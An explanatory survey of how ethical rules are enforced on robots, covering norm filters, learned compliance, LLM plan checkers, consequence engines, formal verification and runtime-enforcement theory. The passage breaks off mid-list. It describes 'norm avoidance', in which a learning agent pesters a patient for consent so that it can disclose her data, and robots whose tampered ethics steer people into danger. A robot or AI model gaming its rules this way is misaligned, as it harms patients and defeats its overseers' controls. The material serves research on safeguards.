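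Without the supervisor, the agent would send the readings. The supervisor removes that option and silence, leaving only the explanation, so the agent explains. The filter therefore both blocks the disclosure and makes the robot perform a duty. This works because the agent must choose from a complete list of actions at every step, and the list includes "say nothing".

Duties with a deadline are harder to enforce with a filter that judges one step at a time. If a robot has five minutes to wake a patient, standing in the corridor breaks no norm during the first minute or the second, so the filter lets the robot stay there until it is too late to reach the bed. To prevent this, the theory would need a norm such as "set off by 12:33", and someone would have to work out the travel time.

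Sometimes every action breaks a norm. If the loudspeaker and the tablet both fail, the robot can't explain anything, and the table leaves it only two options, sending the readings or saying nothing. Neufeld and colleagues have the supervisor choose the least bad action in such cases. Counting broken norms gives the right answer here, because one option breaks one norm and the other breaks two. But suppose a patient's blood sugar is falling during quiet hour, and the only way left to reach a nurse is to announce it over the ward's loudspeakers. The announcement breaks the bans on sharing and noise, while silence breaks only the duty to alert the nurse, so a plain count would keep the robot silent. The developers therefore need to rank or weight the norms, which raises the same difficulties as the rulebooks for self-driving cars.

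### Training the agent to comply

A supervisor that only filters actions does not change the agent's preferences. The robot in the example still rates sending the readings at 10, and would send them if the supervisor failed. Alcaraz describes several systems that use the norms during training, so that the agent learns to avoid violations itself.

Neufeld's later design, a norm-guided learning agent, labels each state that the agent visits. It applies norms to these labels to determine whether the agent has committed a violation, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to put compliance ahead of reward. In AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, judging components assess the agent's behaviour against moral values. AJAR converts their judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. If the two are simply added, the task reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation.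 For example, if answering a visitor earns 10 points and a leak loses 8, the agent still gains 2 points by answering and leaking. Putting compliance first avoids this problem, however large the reward.

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds advisers that argue about whether a norm applies. They represent people or institutions with a stake in the robot's behaviour. In Jiminy, an earlier architecture on which the thesis builds, examples include the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. Each adviser can give reasons that defeat a norm in the current situation, and further reasons that reinstate it. For instance, suppose a visitor asks for a patient's readings while the ban on sharing is in force. The patient signed a consent form last month, which defeats the ban, but she withdrew her consent this morning, which defeats the consent and reinstates the ban. This has much the same structure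 as one "unless" clause inside another, except that the reasons can come from parties who disagree.

Writing all these reasons by hand would take a long time, so the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. For a rule about consent, asking a lawyer would be much better. The algorithm makes more sense for informal norms, where people reliably recognise exceptions but would struggle to list them all in advance.

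The thesis also identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent can learn to get round a norm instead of following it, for example by bringing about a situation in which the norm no longer applies. Suppose the care robot earns reward for answering requests, and the ban on sharing lapses when the patient consents. The robot could learn to ask her for consent every ten minutes until she gives in. The blocking filter would then allow each disclosure because she has consented, and an enforcer that adds duties would not detect a violation either.

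Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance in learning agents, and distinguishes cases where the agent itself defeated the norm from cases where something else did. A rule writer could use the same distinction without learning, by counting consent only if the patient offered it or the robot had asked once. The rule writer would still have to notice which exceptions the robot can cause.

Training and blocking work well together because a trained agent would propose fewer forbidden actions, so the filter would interrupt it less often but still cover the cases that training missed. Training alone gives no firm assurance, and Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

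### When a language model writes the plan

A robot can also use a large language model as its planner. Someone says "Tidy up and tell Mr Rossi's family how he's getting on", and the model produces a list of steps. The model can produce too many different plans for anyone to attach a duty or a variant to each. A blocking layer is better suited to this because it can check the steps without information about how the model chose them.

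To check a robot's plan, the checker has to connect general rules to the particular scene, which engineers call grounding. The rule "Do not disclose medical data to unauthorised people" doesn't identify any particular person or object. The checker therefore needs a description of the room: Mr Rossi is in the bed by the window, his daughter is beside him, another patient's visitor is in the doorway, and the wall screen faces the door. For this room, the rule becomes "do not show Mr Rossi's chart on the wall screen while the visitor is in the doorway". A program can compare this version with each step of the plan.

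A second language model could do the grounding, since recognising that a screen facing a door discloses things to people in the doorway requires some knowledge of the world. This model could also make mistakes, so it should at least work separately from the planner and take its rules only from the centre's staff, so that nothing said in the room can change them. The checker can use ordinary logic to compare the grounded rule with the plan, which gives the same answer every time. It has to repeat the comparison as the robot works, because the visitor may arrive after the plan has passed the first check.

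Such a checker should be judged on both how many unsafe plans it lets through and how many safe plans it blocks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and the checker blocks 96% of the unsafe plans and 4% of the safe ones. The robot then executes 2 unsafe plans and loses 38 safe ones, so about 44% of the 86 blocked plans were safe. A checker that blocked every plan would let no unsafe ones through, but it would also block all 950 safe ones, which on a hospital ward might include fetching a nurse.

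Removing only the step that breaks a rule keeps more of the plan than rejecting all of it, but it isn't always safe. Suppose a robot plans to put a tray with a bowl of hot soup on the table beside a patient's bed and then help the patient sit up. Another patient's papers cover the table, and a rule forbids the robot to touch them, so the checker deletes the first step. The robot then starts helping the patient sit up while still holding the soup. After any deletion, the checker has to check the remaining steps again or send the plan back to the planner with the reason for the deletion.

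## Checking predicted consequences before acting

In the hot soup example, the relevant rule is that nobody should come to harm. Because this rule concerns an outcome, software can apply it only by predicting the result of each action, including standing still.

### Simulating every action first

For *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs while the robot is working. It starts from the current positions of the robot and anyone nearby, and simulates what would happen to all of them after each action the robot could take. A second program scores the danger as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

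In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

An ethical layer then applies this rule:

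```
IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
   THEN allow the actions that are safe for the robot
   ELSE allow the actions that are least unsafe for the human
```

The robot goes ahead right. Ordinary collision avoidance would forbid this, but a bump is less harmful than a fall. Actions also count as "equally safe" for a person when none of them can save her. If the robot couldn't reach her in time, every action would score 10 for her, and the robot would again choose the action safest for itself. Shouting a warning might help, but the engine can evaluate this only if someone has added it to the list of actions, along with a model of how people respond to shouts.

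Robohub, a robotics website, describes the engine as a governor that determines only what the robot must not do. This restriction made little difference in the experiments, because the controller proposed every available action and the engine could choose one by vetoing all the others.

The engine had half a second for each decision. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and Winfield and colleagues had it look 10 seconds ahead, which determined how many actions it could try:

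*600 × 0.5 s ÷ 10 s = 30 actions*

Looking a minute ahead would leave time for only five actions, and looking five minutes ahead, the time that rule S5 allows for waking a patient, would leave time for one.

### One "human", then two

The team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and others stood in for humans. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, that the stand-ins could not detect. They did swerve around obstacles, so the robot with the engine could rescue one by moving into its path. An overhead tracking system supplied every robot's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop.

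| Trial | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | Not stated | It avoided the hole every time |
| One "human" | Not stated | The robot diverted it every time |
| Two "humans" | 33 | The robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs, and both in 9% |

In the last trial, these percentages correspond to 19 and 3 runs, so the robot rescued exactly one "human" in 16 runs and neither in 14. With only 33 runs, the true rate of rescuing at least one could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 73%.

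### Why the robot saved neither

The two "humans" started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. When the engine detected both dangers at once, its scores favoured neither. The robot moved as if to rescue both, reached neither in time and then carried on to its own destination. Winfield (2014) shows one such run in *On internal models, part 2* and calls the behaviour "dithering".

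The engine runs a new simulation every half second, which corrects errors in the previous one. But the engine keeps no record of whom the robot set out to help, so nothing commits the robot to a rescue it has begun.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first. The robot dealt with that one and occasionally had time for the other.

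A tie-breaking rule would help. The team deliberately left one out because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but a weaker reason not to choose at random. Random choice favours nobody and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failed runs. The robot would also have to stick to its choice, for example by switching only if the other rescue became clearly more promising, because otherwise it could pick a different person every half second.

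Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine with an explicit order of priority. The engine first keeps the actions that are best for humans, then picks from those the ones that are best for the robot. It adds up the harm to all humans, so the choice between helping two equally endangered people is still a tie. The code would also accept a ranking of individuals, which would break the tie, but someone would have to specify whose life takes priority.

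### Explicit rules on top of the simulator

The e-puck's working software gave each possible destination a single number instead of using the if-then rule directly. The number combined a pull towards the robot's goal with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger. Such a number is hard to verify or to explain to an accident investigator.

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced the number with explicit rules. Their ethical layer works as follows:

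1. The robot's controller proposes some tasks, such as walking to object A or object B.
2. A simulator predicts how close each task would leave the human and the robot to danger, and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three new ones. Each sends the robot to a point on the human's predicted path.
4. The simulator tests these as well, and a decision module selects the best task.
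5. A recorder logs the predictions, the comparisons and the choice.

The decision module compares tasks by the human's safety first, then by obedience to a human's order, then by the robot's own safety. These priorities are Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which the team used as a familiar test case and did not recommend. If tasks are still tied and the human is far from danger, the robot chooses to arrive early and wait. If the human is close to danger, it chooses a short walk, because walking carries some risk of falling.

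Each safety comparison has a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the human 2 metres from danger counts as no worse than one that leaves her 3 metres away. In effect, the module compares

*min(predicted distance, threshold)*

The threshold keeps small changes in the sensor data from flipping the choice between two tasks that are both good enough. Below it, the exact distances still affect the choice. Two people close to a hole are in that range, so thresholds alone would not have stopped the e-puck from wavering. Bremner and colleagues tested only one endangered "human".

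The experiments used two NAO humanoid robots, which walked at 2 and 4 centimetres per second. When the "human" headed for the dangerous object, the layer compared five tasks: walking to either of the two objects or to one of three interception points. Two of the points kept the "human" safe, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. Its predictions of walking times were slightly wrong, so it met the "human" from the side instead of stepping into its path. With the extra rules switched on and the danger thresholds reduced to 1 metre, the robot chose a later point, which gave it enough spare time to make up for the prediction error and be standing on the path when the "human" came.

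For each experiment, the paper describes one run that the team considered representative, so it gives no success rate to compare with the e-puck's 58%.

### What the proof covers

Bremner and colleagues used a model checker to test the decision module with every combination of inputs it could receive. They checked three properties, one for each law. The first is that the module never selects a task if another would leave the human in significantly less danger.

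| Tasks to compare | Assumption about the inputs | Time per property | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43 to 52 seconds | 1,192 |
| 3 | None | Stopped after a week | Unknown |
| 3 | Preferences are consistent | 64 to 76 hours | 1,708,076 |

The check assumes that preferences between tasks are never circular. Without this assumption, it also had to cover inputs in which task 1 is preferred to task 2, task 2 to task 3, and task 3 to task 1. No task is best in that case, so the module selects nothing. The assumption is reasonable because real distances can't produce such a cycle.

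In the rescue experiment, the module compared five tasks, more than the checker ever handled. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is enough because the planner adds three, but the module has to compare those with the controller's two. Five tasks will still have a best one if no two tie on the last criterion, because comparing distances up to a threshold, one criterion after another, always produces a consistent ranking. However, this argument is about the rules on paper and doesn't show that the program implements them correctly.

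The checker worked on a model that software had generated from the decision module's Python code, not on the code itself. The proof did not cover the simulator, planner, tracking cameras or walking software. It shows that the module selects the best task according to the predictions it receives. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a patient will stop at the top of the stairs, the module will leave her alone, because that is the best choice according to the prediction.

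Dennis and colleagues had tried to verify the outcome as well. They put the robot, a hole and two "humans" on a grid of 25 squares, where each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a "human". They did prove that a "human" never falls in if the robot has detected the danger and has a safe path to that "human". However, Bremner and colleagues report that the probabilities calculated from the grid differed greatly from those measured with real robots.

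### Turning the machinery against people

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrates this with a guessing game. One NAO robot plays a human who walks towards one of two buttons without knowing which wins. A second NAO, which has that information, can do nothing, go to either button itself or point to either one, and its simulator assumes that the "human" will follow its advice.

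The software gives each predicted outcome two scores, *q*(human) and *q*(robot). Each is close to 0 if that player ends up at the wrong button, and close to 1 if the player ends up a metre or more away from it. The robot then takes the action with the highest total. Changing the one line of code that calculates this total produced three different robots:

| Total score | What the robot did |
|---|---|
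| *q*(human) | Pointed out the right button when the "human" was heading for the wrong one |
| *q*(robot) | Went to the right button itself, whatever the "human" wanted |
| −*q*(human) | Pointed to the wrong button when the "human" was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield consider several defences. Manufacturers could make the ethical settings impossible for users to change, which prevents mistakes but not hacking. They could encrypt the rules, but determined attackers may steal the keys. They could have the robot confirm its rules with a secure server and run without ethical rules if the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that any of these defences would stop the most determined attackers, and they question whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should contain ethical decision-making at all.

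The server defence looks unwise for a care robot. An attacker could switch off the rule that protects medical data just by cutting the connection. Keeping the last rules the robot had confirmed would be safer.

They argue more broadly that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, which makes it a convenient target. That is true, but a few rules are also easier to guard and inspect than behaviour scattered through thousands of lines of code. With explicit rules like those of Bremner and colleagues, a manufacturer could rerun the proof before accepting any update. A reversed safety rule would fail the two-task check in under a minute. A cleverer attacker would change the simulator's record of which object is dangerous instead of the rules. The proof would still succeed, and the robot, still following its rules, would steer people into danger.

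Someone could also tamper with SLEEC rules, but the care robot's enforcer has no model of how people respond to advice, so it could not use the tampered rules to search for the most effective way to mislead a patient.

### Predictors that learn

Programmers wrote the simulators in these experiments by hand, under strong assumptions. The e-puck's engine assumed that a "human" keeps going in a straight line at a constant speed, and it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) identifies the model of the human as potentially the hardest part to build, but argues that it needs to be only as detailed as the robot's job requires. RIBA, a robot that lifts patients out of bed, uses a model of the human body to estimate whether the patient is comfortable.

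A learned world model can replace a hand-written simulator. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. Software can run it forward for each candidate plan and check the predicted situations against the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, the 2026 paper that uses Defeasible Deontic Logic, applies legal rules to such planning.

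A learned model can capture patterns that no programmer would think to write down, such as patients reaching for the bed rail before they stand. It also makes rule checks harder in three ways.

Errors accumulate, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a model gets each one-second step right 98% of the time, independently, a ten-second prediction is right throughout 82% of the time and a one-minute prediction only 30% of the time. (These figures and those below are illustrative.)

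Searching for a safe plan also tends to turn up plans that the model wrongly rates as safe. Suppose all 30 candidate plans are harmful, and the model independently has a 2% chance of rating each one safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and the robot will then choose a harmful plan. Hand-written simulators have this weakness too, but their programmers can read the assumptions behind a bad prediction.

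The robot's predictive model may output images or lists of numbers, but the rules depend on whether statements such as "the patient is asleep" are true. The software therefore has to run its detectors on the predicted data to check these statements, and a detector that works on camera images may be less reliable on generated ones.

### Prediction compared with a check on the present

| | Check on present conditions | Consequence engine |
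|---|---|---|
| Speed in tests | 76 milliseconds on average to produce an obligation (SLEEC@run.time) | One decision every half second (e-puck) or about every second (NAO) |
| What adds to the work | More rules and conditions | More actions, a longer horizon, more people to simulate |
| Horizon | None, unless the rule's author builds one in | 10 seconds for the e-puck |
| Sources of error | Sensing | Sensing, plus the models of the robot, the people and the surroundings |
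| Situation that no rule describes | No response | A response, if the simulator can represent the situation |

Suppose a confused patient is walking towards a staircase at 1 metre per second, and the robot needs three seconds to reach her. A rule that applies only when she is within a metre of the stairs gives the robot one second, which is too little. Widening the condition to four metres gives it enough time, but the robot will then also step in front of everyone who walks past. A consequence engine that predicts movement five seconds ahead can identify the people whose path leads to the stairs.

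That forecast may be wrong. If the engine misjudges her direction by 10 degrees, its prediction is off by almost 90 centimetres after five metres, which could be enough to confuse the stairs with the door beside them. Unnecessary rescues also do harm. With the e-puck's scores, a bump counts as 4 and a fall as 10, so blocking her path reduces the expected harm only if she has more than a 40% chance of falling. The if-then rule can't take this probability into account because it treats each simulated outcome as certain.

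Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can assess privacy among small groups, such as families and health workers, or threats to autonomy. Most of the care robot's nine rules concern such matters. Unlike a physics simulator, a consent record can show whether a patient would mind her daughter seeing her glucose readings.

Prediction could still help with particular conditions. For "at risk of hypoglycaemia" in S5, the monitor could run a predictor and pass the result to the enforcer as a true-or-false value. However, this would not compare the robot's options. To find out whether a spoken reminder would wake the patient in the next bed, the software would have to simulate the reminder, derive the resulting conditions and check them against the rules. The care robot's runtime model takes less than two milliseconds per step, so it would need at most about 60 milliseconds to check 30 simulated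 actions. The simulation would account for nearly all the computing time and most of the error.

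## Which ethical rules can be enforced at all

Software could not enforce every ethical rule, even with perfect sensors and a robot that carried out every task. Some rules depend on what a patient chooses to do, and there are others that no one could ever prove had been broken. The theory of these limits comes from computer security.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or could have done instead. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Three facts about the monitor lead to this result:

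- It observes a single run, so the rule has to judge each run separately.
- The program might stop at any time, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- It has to intervene after a finite time, so every breach must show at some definite point.

One of his examples is a program that may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

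A rule that a seller must deliver a service once the customer has paid is harder to enforce. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else, but it can't make the program deliver. If the program stops before delivering, none of the steps it took was wrong. Similarly, halting a care robot prevents it from disclosing a patient's readings but doesn't bring a nurse to the patient.

Halting the program can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds.

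### Soundness and transparency

A robot that never moves can't break a ban on any movement. To exclude such solutions, researchers require more of an enforcer than that the rule holds. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define two requirements. Write *x* for what the system would have done by itself and *y* for what it does under enforcement:

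- Soundness: *y* always obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if *x* already obeys the rule, *y* is the same as *x* or equivalent to it.

What counts as equivalent depends on the system. For a care robot, greeting a patient half a second later would presumably be equivalent, but greeting her in a different language would not.

Transparency limits a monitor's interference only with systems that obey the rule. If a robot once tried to share a patient's readings without consent, the monitor could block all sharing for a year, even with the patient's own physician, and still be sound and transparent. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) therefore adds "eventual transparency", which requires the monitor to stop interfering once the system's remaining behaviour complies.

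The tests of SLEEC@run.time establish neither soundness nor transparency in this sense, because they included no planner whose actions the enforcer could have changed.

### Inserting, suppressing and delaying actions

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can also suppress actions and insert new ones. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. It can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete and legal. Databases handle money transfers in a similar way, so that money never leaves one account without arriving in the other.

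This allows an edit automaton to enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it complies at infinitely many points, even if it doesn't comply in between. For example, a rule might require any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds the program's actions until the audit. If the audit never comes, no actions are executed, and the rule is still satisfied because a program that does nothing complies.

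Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited*, enforce rules about time by delaying events. One rule requires at least 5 time units between requests to a server. If requests arrive at times 4 and 5, the enforcer passes on the first immediately and holds the second until time 9. It keeps the events in order and releases each as early as the rule allows, which Pinisetty and colleagues call optimality. This method does not work for some timed rules, because by the time a later event shows that the sequence is correct, it may be too late to release the first event. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* describes an enforcer that can also drop an event when no delay would help.

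These methods work much better for messages than for movements. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then cancel the email. A push is harder to handle because no later action can undo it. If a patient is losing her balance, a robot also can't wait for the monitor to confirm that the whole sequence of movements is legal before steadying her.

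Pinisetty and colleagues also assume that delaying one event has no effect on later ones, that the enforcer takes no time to compute, and that communication is reliable. None of these assumptions holds for a care robot. If the enforcer held back an arm movement for four seconds, the robot's sensors would show that the arm hadn't moved, its planner would react, and the patient would probably have moved as well.

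In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for physical systems, whose state keeps changing between commands. Their example is a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the one in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, while the other car drives at a constant 13.89 metres per second. The enforcer's model of the rule allows acceleration only when the gap is at least about 100 metres.

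| Time | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 seconds |
| 5.22 seconds | None | Inserts "cruise", because the gap has fallen below 100 metres |
| 9 seconds | Accelerate | Suppresses it at a gap of 79 metres |
| 10.67 seconds | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The enforcer can calculate the first delay because the gap grows by 3.89 metres per second and so reaches 100 metres after 5 ÷ 3.89 ≈ 1.29 seconds. It also intervenes long before the gap falls to 10 metres. The model is therefore stricter than the original rule, which a brief acceleration at 79 metres would not break. This is a reasonable trade-off for a car with known equations of motion, but developers have no comparable equations for a patient.

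### Four rules for a care robot

Take a robot that works in patients' bedrooms as well as at training and mealtimes, with these four rules:

| Rule | Earliest proof of a breach | What the enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter while the user undresses | The moment of entry | Control over the robot's movement, and room to stop |
| Wake her within 5 minutes or alert the nurse | The deadline, if the robot has done neither | The ability to send the alert |
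| Eventually honour the user's wish | None | A deadline |
| Treat patients equally over a month | None within a single session | A record of everyone's treatment, or a stricter rule |

The rule "never enter while the user undresses" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the robot at the door. A monitor could not enforce "never be in the room while the user undresses", because the user can start undressing while the robot is clearing away her lunch. The monitor can then only make the robot leave.

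The robot also needs room to stop. If it moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes in half a metre, it travels 60 centimetres before stopping. It will therefore enter if she starts undressing when it is closer to the door than that. De Niza and colleagues handle the same problem for their fenced drone by defining a state as "enforceable" if some action leads from it to another enforceable state. The enforcer keeps the drone out of positions inside the fence from which it could no longer stop in time, because they aren't enforceable.

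Developers could add a stricter rule requiring the care robot to slow to 0.2 metres per second and knock before entering any bedroom. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at that speed the robot would need only about 4 centimetres to react and stop. It would also slow down for patients who are fully dressed, which would make its behaviour somewhat less transparent.

**Wake her within 5 minutes or alert the nurse.** A breach happens at a definite time, so this is a safety property too, but halting the robot would guarantee a breach, so the enforcer must be able to insert an action. "Wake her within 5 minutes" would not be enforceable by itself, because a deep sleeper may not respond. The option to alert the nurse makes the rule enforceable, because the robot controls whether it sends an alert.

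The care robot's actual rule, S5, is slightly weaker, because its nurse alert has no deadline of its own. Under a literal reading, a robot that hasn't called anyone by 3 o'clock could still comply by calling at 4. Requiring the alert within ten seconds of the missed deadline would fix this.

**Eventually honour the user's wish.** Suppose a patient wants to eat lunch by the window. However long she has waited, the robot could still move her tomorrow, so no record of past days proves a breach. If the enforcer keeps waiting, the robot may never move her. If it inserts the task today, it may violate transparency by changing a run in which the robot would have complied by itself.

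An edit automaton would withhold all the robot's other actions until the robot had honoured the wish. A robot that stopped serving meals and calling nurses in the meantime would do far more harm than a badly placed chair. The method also fails when wishes overlap. Ligatti and colleagues show this for programs that open and close several resources. If a new wish always arrives before the robot has honoured the last one, some wish is always outstanding, even though the robot eventually honours each one. A deadline, such as lunchtime tomorrow, solves both problems if the robot has time to meet it.

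A rule may require a robot to treat patients equally over a month. If each training session is a separate run, no single run can show whether the robot follows this rule. Schneider distinguishes properties, which are judged on each run separately, from more general policies, which can depend on comparing runs. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that encryption keys must be evenly distributed over all possible values, which cannot be checked from a single key.

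Developers can turn some forms of equality into a property by treating the whole month as one run. For example, a rule might require that every patient has received the same amount of the robot's time by the end of the month. If one patient is 120 minutes behind another and the robot can give her at most 30 extra minutes a day, the enforcer must intervene at least four days before the month ends for her to catch up.

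Equal minutes are only a proxy for equal treatment. Whether the robot would have called a nurse sooner for the same patient had she been Italian depends on a run that never took place. Schneider describes the same difficulty with information flow, since whether a secret has influenced an output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Monitors described as preventing such leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. A care robot's developers could likewise withhold patients' nationality and language from its planner. The robot would then break rule S1, which requires it to greet patients in their own language, unless a separate component handled greetings.

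### The ethics state space

De Sanctis and colleagues define enforceability through the situations a robot can be in. Their ethics state space describes the robot and its surroundings, but only in the respects that matter to the ethical principles of the people involved. It has three regions:

- In the **respectful** region, no SLEEC rule is triggered. The definition assumes that the rules are complete for these people and this setting.
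- In the **critical** region, conditions in one or more rules hold. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but corrective actions exist that lead back to the respectful region.
- In the **disregarding** region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. The robot can get there because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete or because it doesn't fulfil its obligations.

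A system is "ethics enforceable" if, for any change of state, there is a set of obligations that will return it to the respectful region when fulfilled. For example, when a patient stops her squats early, the state becomes critical and the robot has to encourage her.

This definition resembles that of the drone's enforceable states, since both require a suitable action to be available. But the drone must never leave the safe area, while the care robot may leave the respectful region as long as it can return. Leaving temporarily is harmless when a patient pauses her exercises, but not when a visitor sees confidential readings, because fulfilling an obligation afterwards can't undo the disclosure.

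### What it means that no rule is triggered

Suppose a patient has consented to sharing her readings and her physician asks for them. The request triggers S3, so the state is critical, just as it would be if a stranger asked. The start of an ordinary training session is critical because S1 requires a greeting, and lunchtime is critical because S6 requires the robot to deliver a meal. A robot that serves people well would spend much of its day in the critical region, while one standing in an empty corridor would be in the respectful region.

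Fulfilling an obligation also doesn't always end the condition that triggered it. After the robot has delivered lunch, the patient is still "ready" and it is still mealtime, so S6 is still triggered. After the robot has encouraged a patient who stopped exercising, S2 stays triggered until she starts again or training time ends. Nothing the robot is obliged to do can make her start, so on a strict reading the care robot is not ethics enforceable.

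De Sanctis and colleagues conclude from their simulated tests that the enforcement subsystem always returned the system to the respectful region. But the published results don't show whether the triggering conditions stopped holding after the robot received its tasks.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the robot shows a stranger the patient's readings and the stranger then leaves. Nobody is asking for data any more, so no rule is triggered and the state counts as respectful. But the robot failed to fulfil an obligation, so it is also in the disregarding region, which it supposedly cannot leave. The definitions contradict each other because "respectful" depends only on present conditions, while "disregarding" depends on what the robot did earlier.

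Without the completeness assumption, an empty rule set would make every state respectful, since there would be no rule to trigger. Deleting S3 would have the same effect on every request for data.

De Sanctis and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say behaviour in the critical region "may be" unacceptable, so the label means that the robot needs to respond, not that it has done wrong. This is a fair answer for the physician's request, but it makes "respectful" an odd name for a state in which the robot merely has no duties. They also list an empty rule set as one way into the disregarding region. They acknowledge that their nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations, a risk they tried to reduce by revising the rules repeatedly and interviewing experts.

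In theory, the completeness assumption settles the case of the empty rule set, but the robot can't check that assumption while it is running. The enforcer outputs nothing both when a situation is harmless and when it is harmful but no rule covers it, so the software can't determine whether the robot is in the respectful or the disregarding region.

Basing the regions on obligations instead of conditions would avoid most of these problems. A state could count as respectful if the robot has broken no obligation and still has time to fulfil any that are open. The state would then be respectful while the robot was answering the physician's request, and the leak would still count as a violation after the stranger had left. The rules would still have to be complete, the enforcer would have to keep a record of past obligations, and somebody would have to decide when an apology or a report to the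 patient is enough to make the state respectful again.

### Obligations the robot cannot carry out

A patient's blood sugar is falling at lunchtime and S5 requires the robot to alert the nurse, but the network is down. Although the enforcer has computed the right obligation, the robot can't fulfil it. De Sanctis and colleagues' scheme puts this robot in the disregarding region, along with a robot that ignored the obligation. The robot can still leave that region if the network recovers, which may take only a minute. The log should also distinguish a robot that couldn't fulfil its obligation from one that ignored it, because the first case calls for a network engineer and the second for a change to the robot's software.

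SLEEC obligations name a capability but not what it depends on. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives every action a duration and preconditions that must hold until the action is finished. In its example of software that plans earthquake relief, building a shelter takes four time units and requires a secured and evacuated area with no shocks. If "alert the nurse" had the precondition "the network is working", the care robot's software could detect before trying that the obligation was impossible to meet while the network was down.

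Shams and colleagues also let their planner break a norm in exchange for a penalty. Setting up a survivors' camp, which needs a shelter, earns 18 points, and building the shelter too soon after a shock loses 5. If building early were the only way to set up the camp, the planner would do it for a net gain of 13. A similar planner on the care robot could compare the remaining options when the alert fails, such as calling out for help or going to find a nurse. If the rules were hard constraints, an approach Shams and colleagues call regimentation, the robot would have no permitted option. The centre could allow the comparison only after the required action has failed, so that the robot doesn't break a rule it could have followed.

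Developers could instead write the failure into the rules. In S2, they could add "unless the network is down, in which case call out for help" as the last exception, after the nurse alert. This works on the nested reading, because the robot reaches the new exception only when it would otherwise have to alert the nurse. But several rules require contact with a nurse, and each would need the same addition. The fallback alert in S5 would still have no alternative.

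It is simpler to define "alert the nurse" once, in the executor, as a sequence of attempts: send a message, sound an alarm, call out, then go and find someone. This sequence has to run on the robot so it still works if the Wi-Fi fails. The order matters because calling out can reveal a patient's condition to everyone in the dining room, and going to find a nurse leaves the patient alone.

The robot could also test the connection before anyone needs it. If no nurse is within earshot and the network is down, the robot can't summon help for a patient who hurts her knee during training. By the drone's standard, starting the session would take the robot into a state that isn't enforceable. The robot should therefore postpone the session until the connection returns or a member of staff can stay in the room.

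## Whether enforcing the rules makes the robot's behaviour ethical

A robot can have rules that are enforceable and a network that works, and still treat people badly. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that their enforcement subsystem ensures compliance with ethical principles at negligible cost in running time. That conclusion depends on five premises, which they do not set out as a list:

1. The rules capture what matters ethically in this setting.
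2. The conditions that the monitor sets are true of the world.
3. The obligations that the enforcer computes match the rules.
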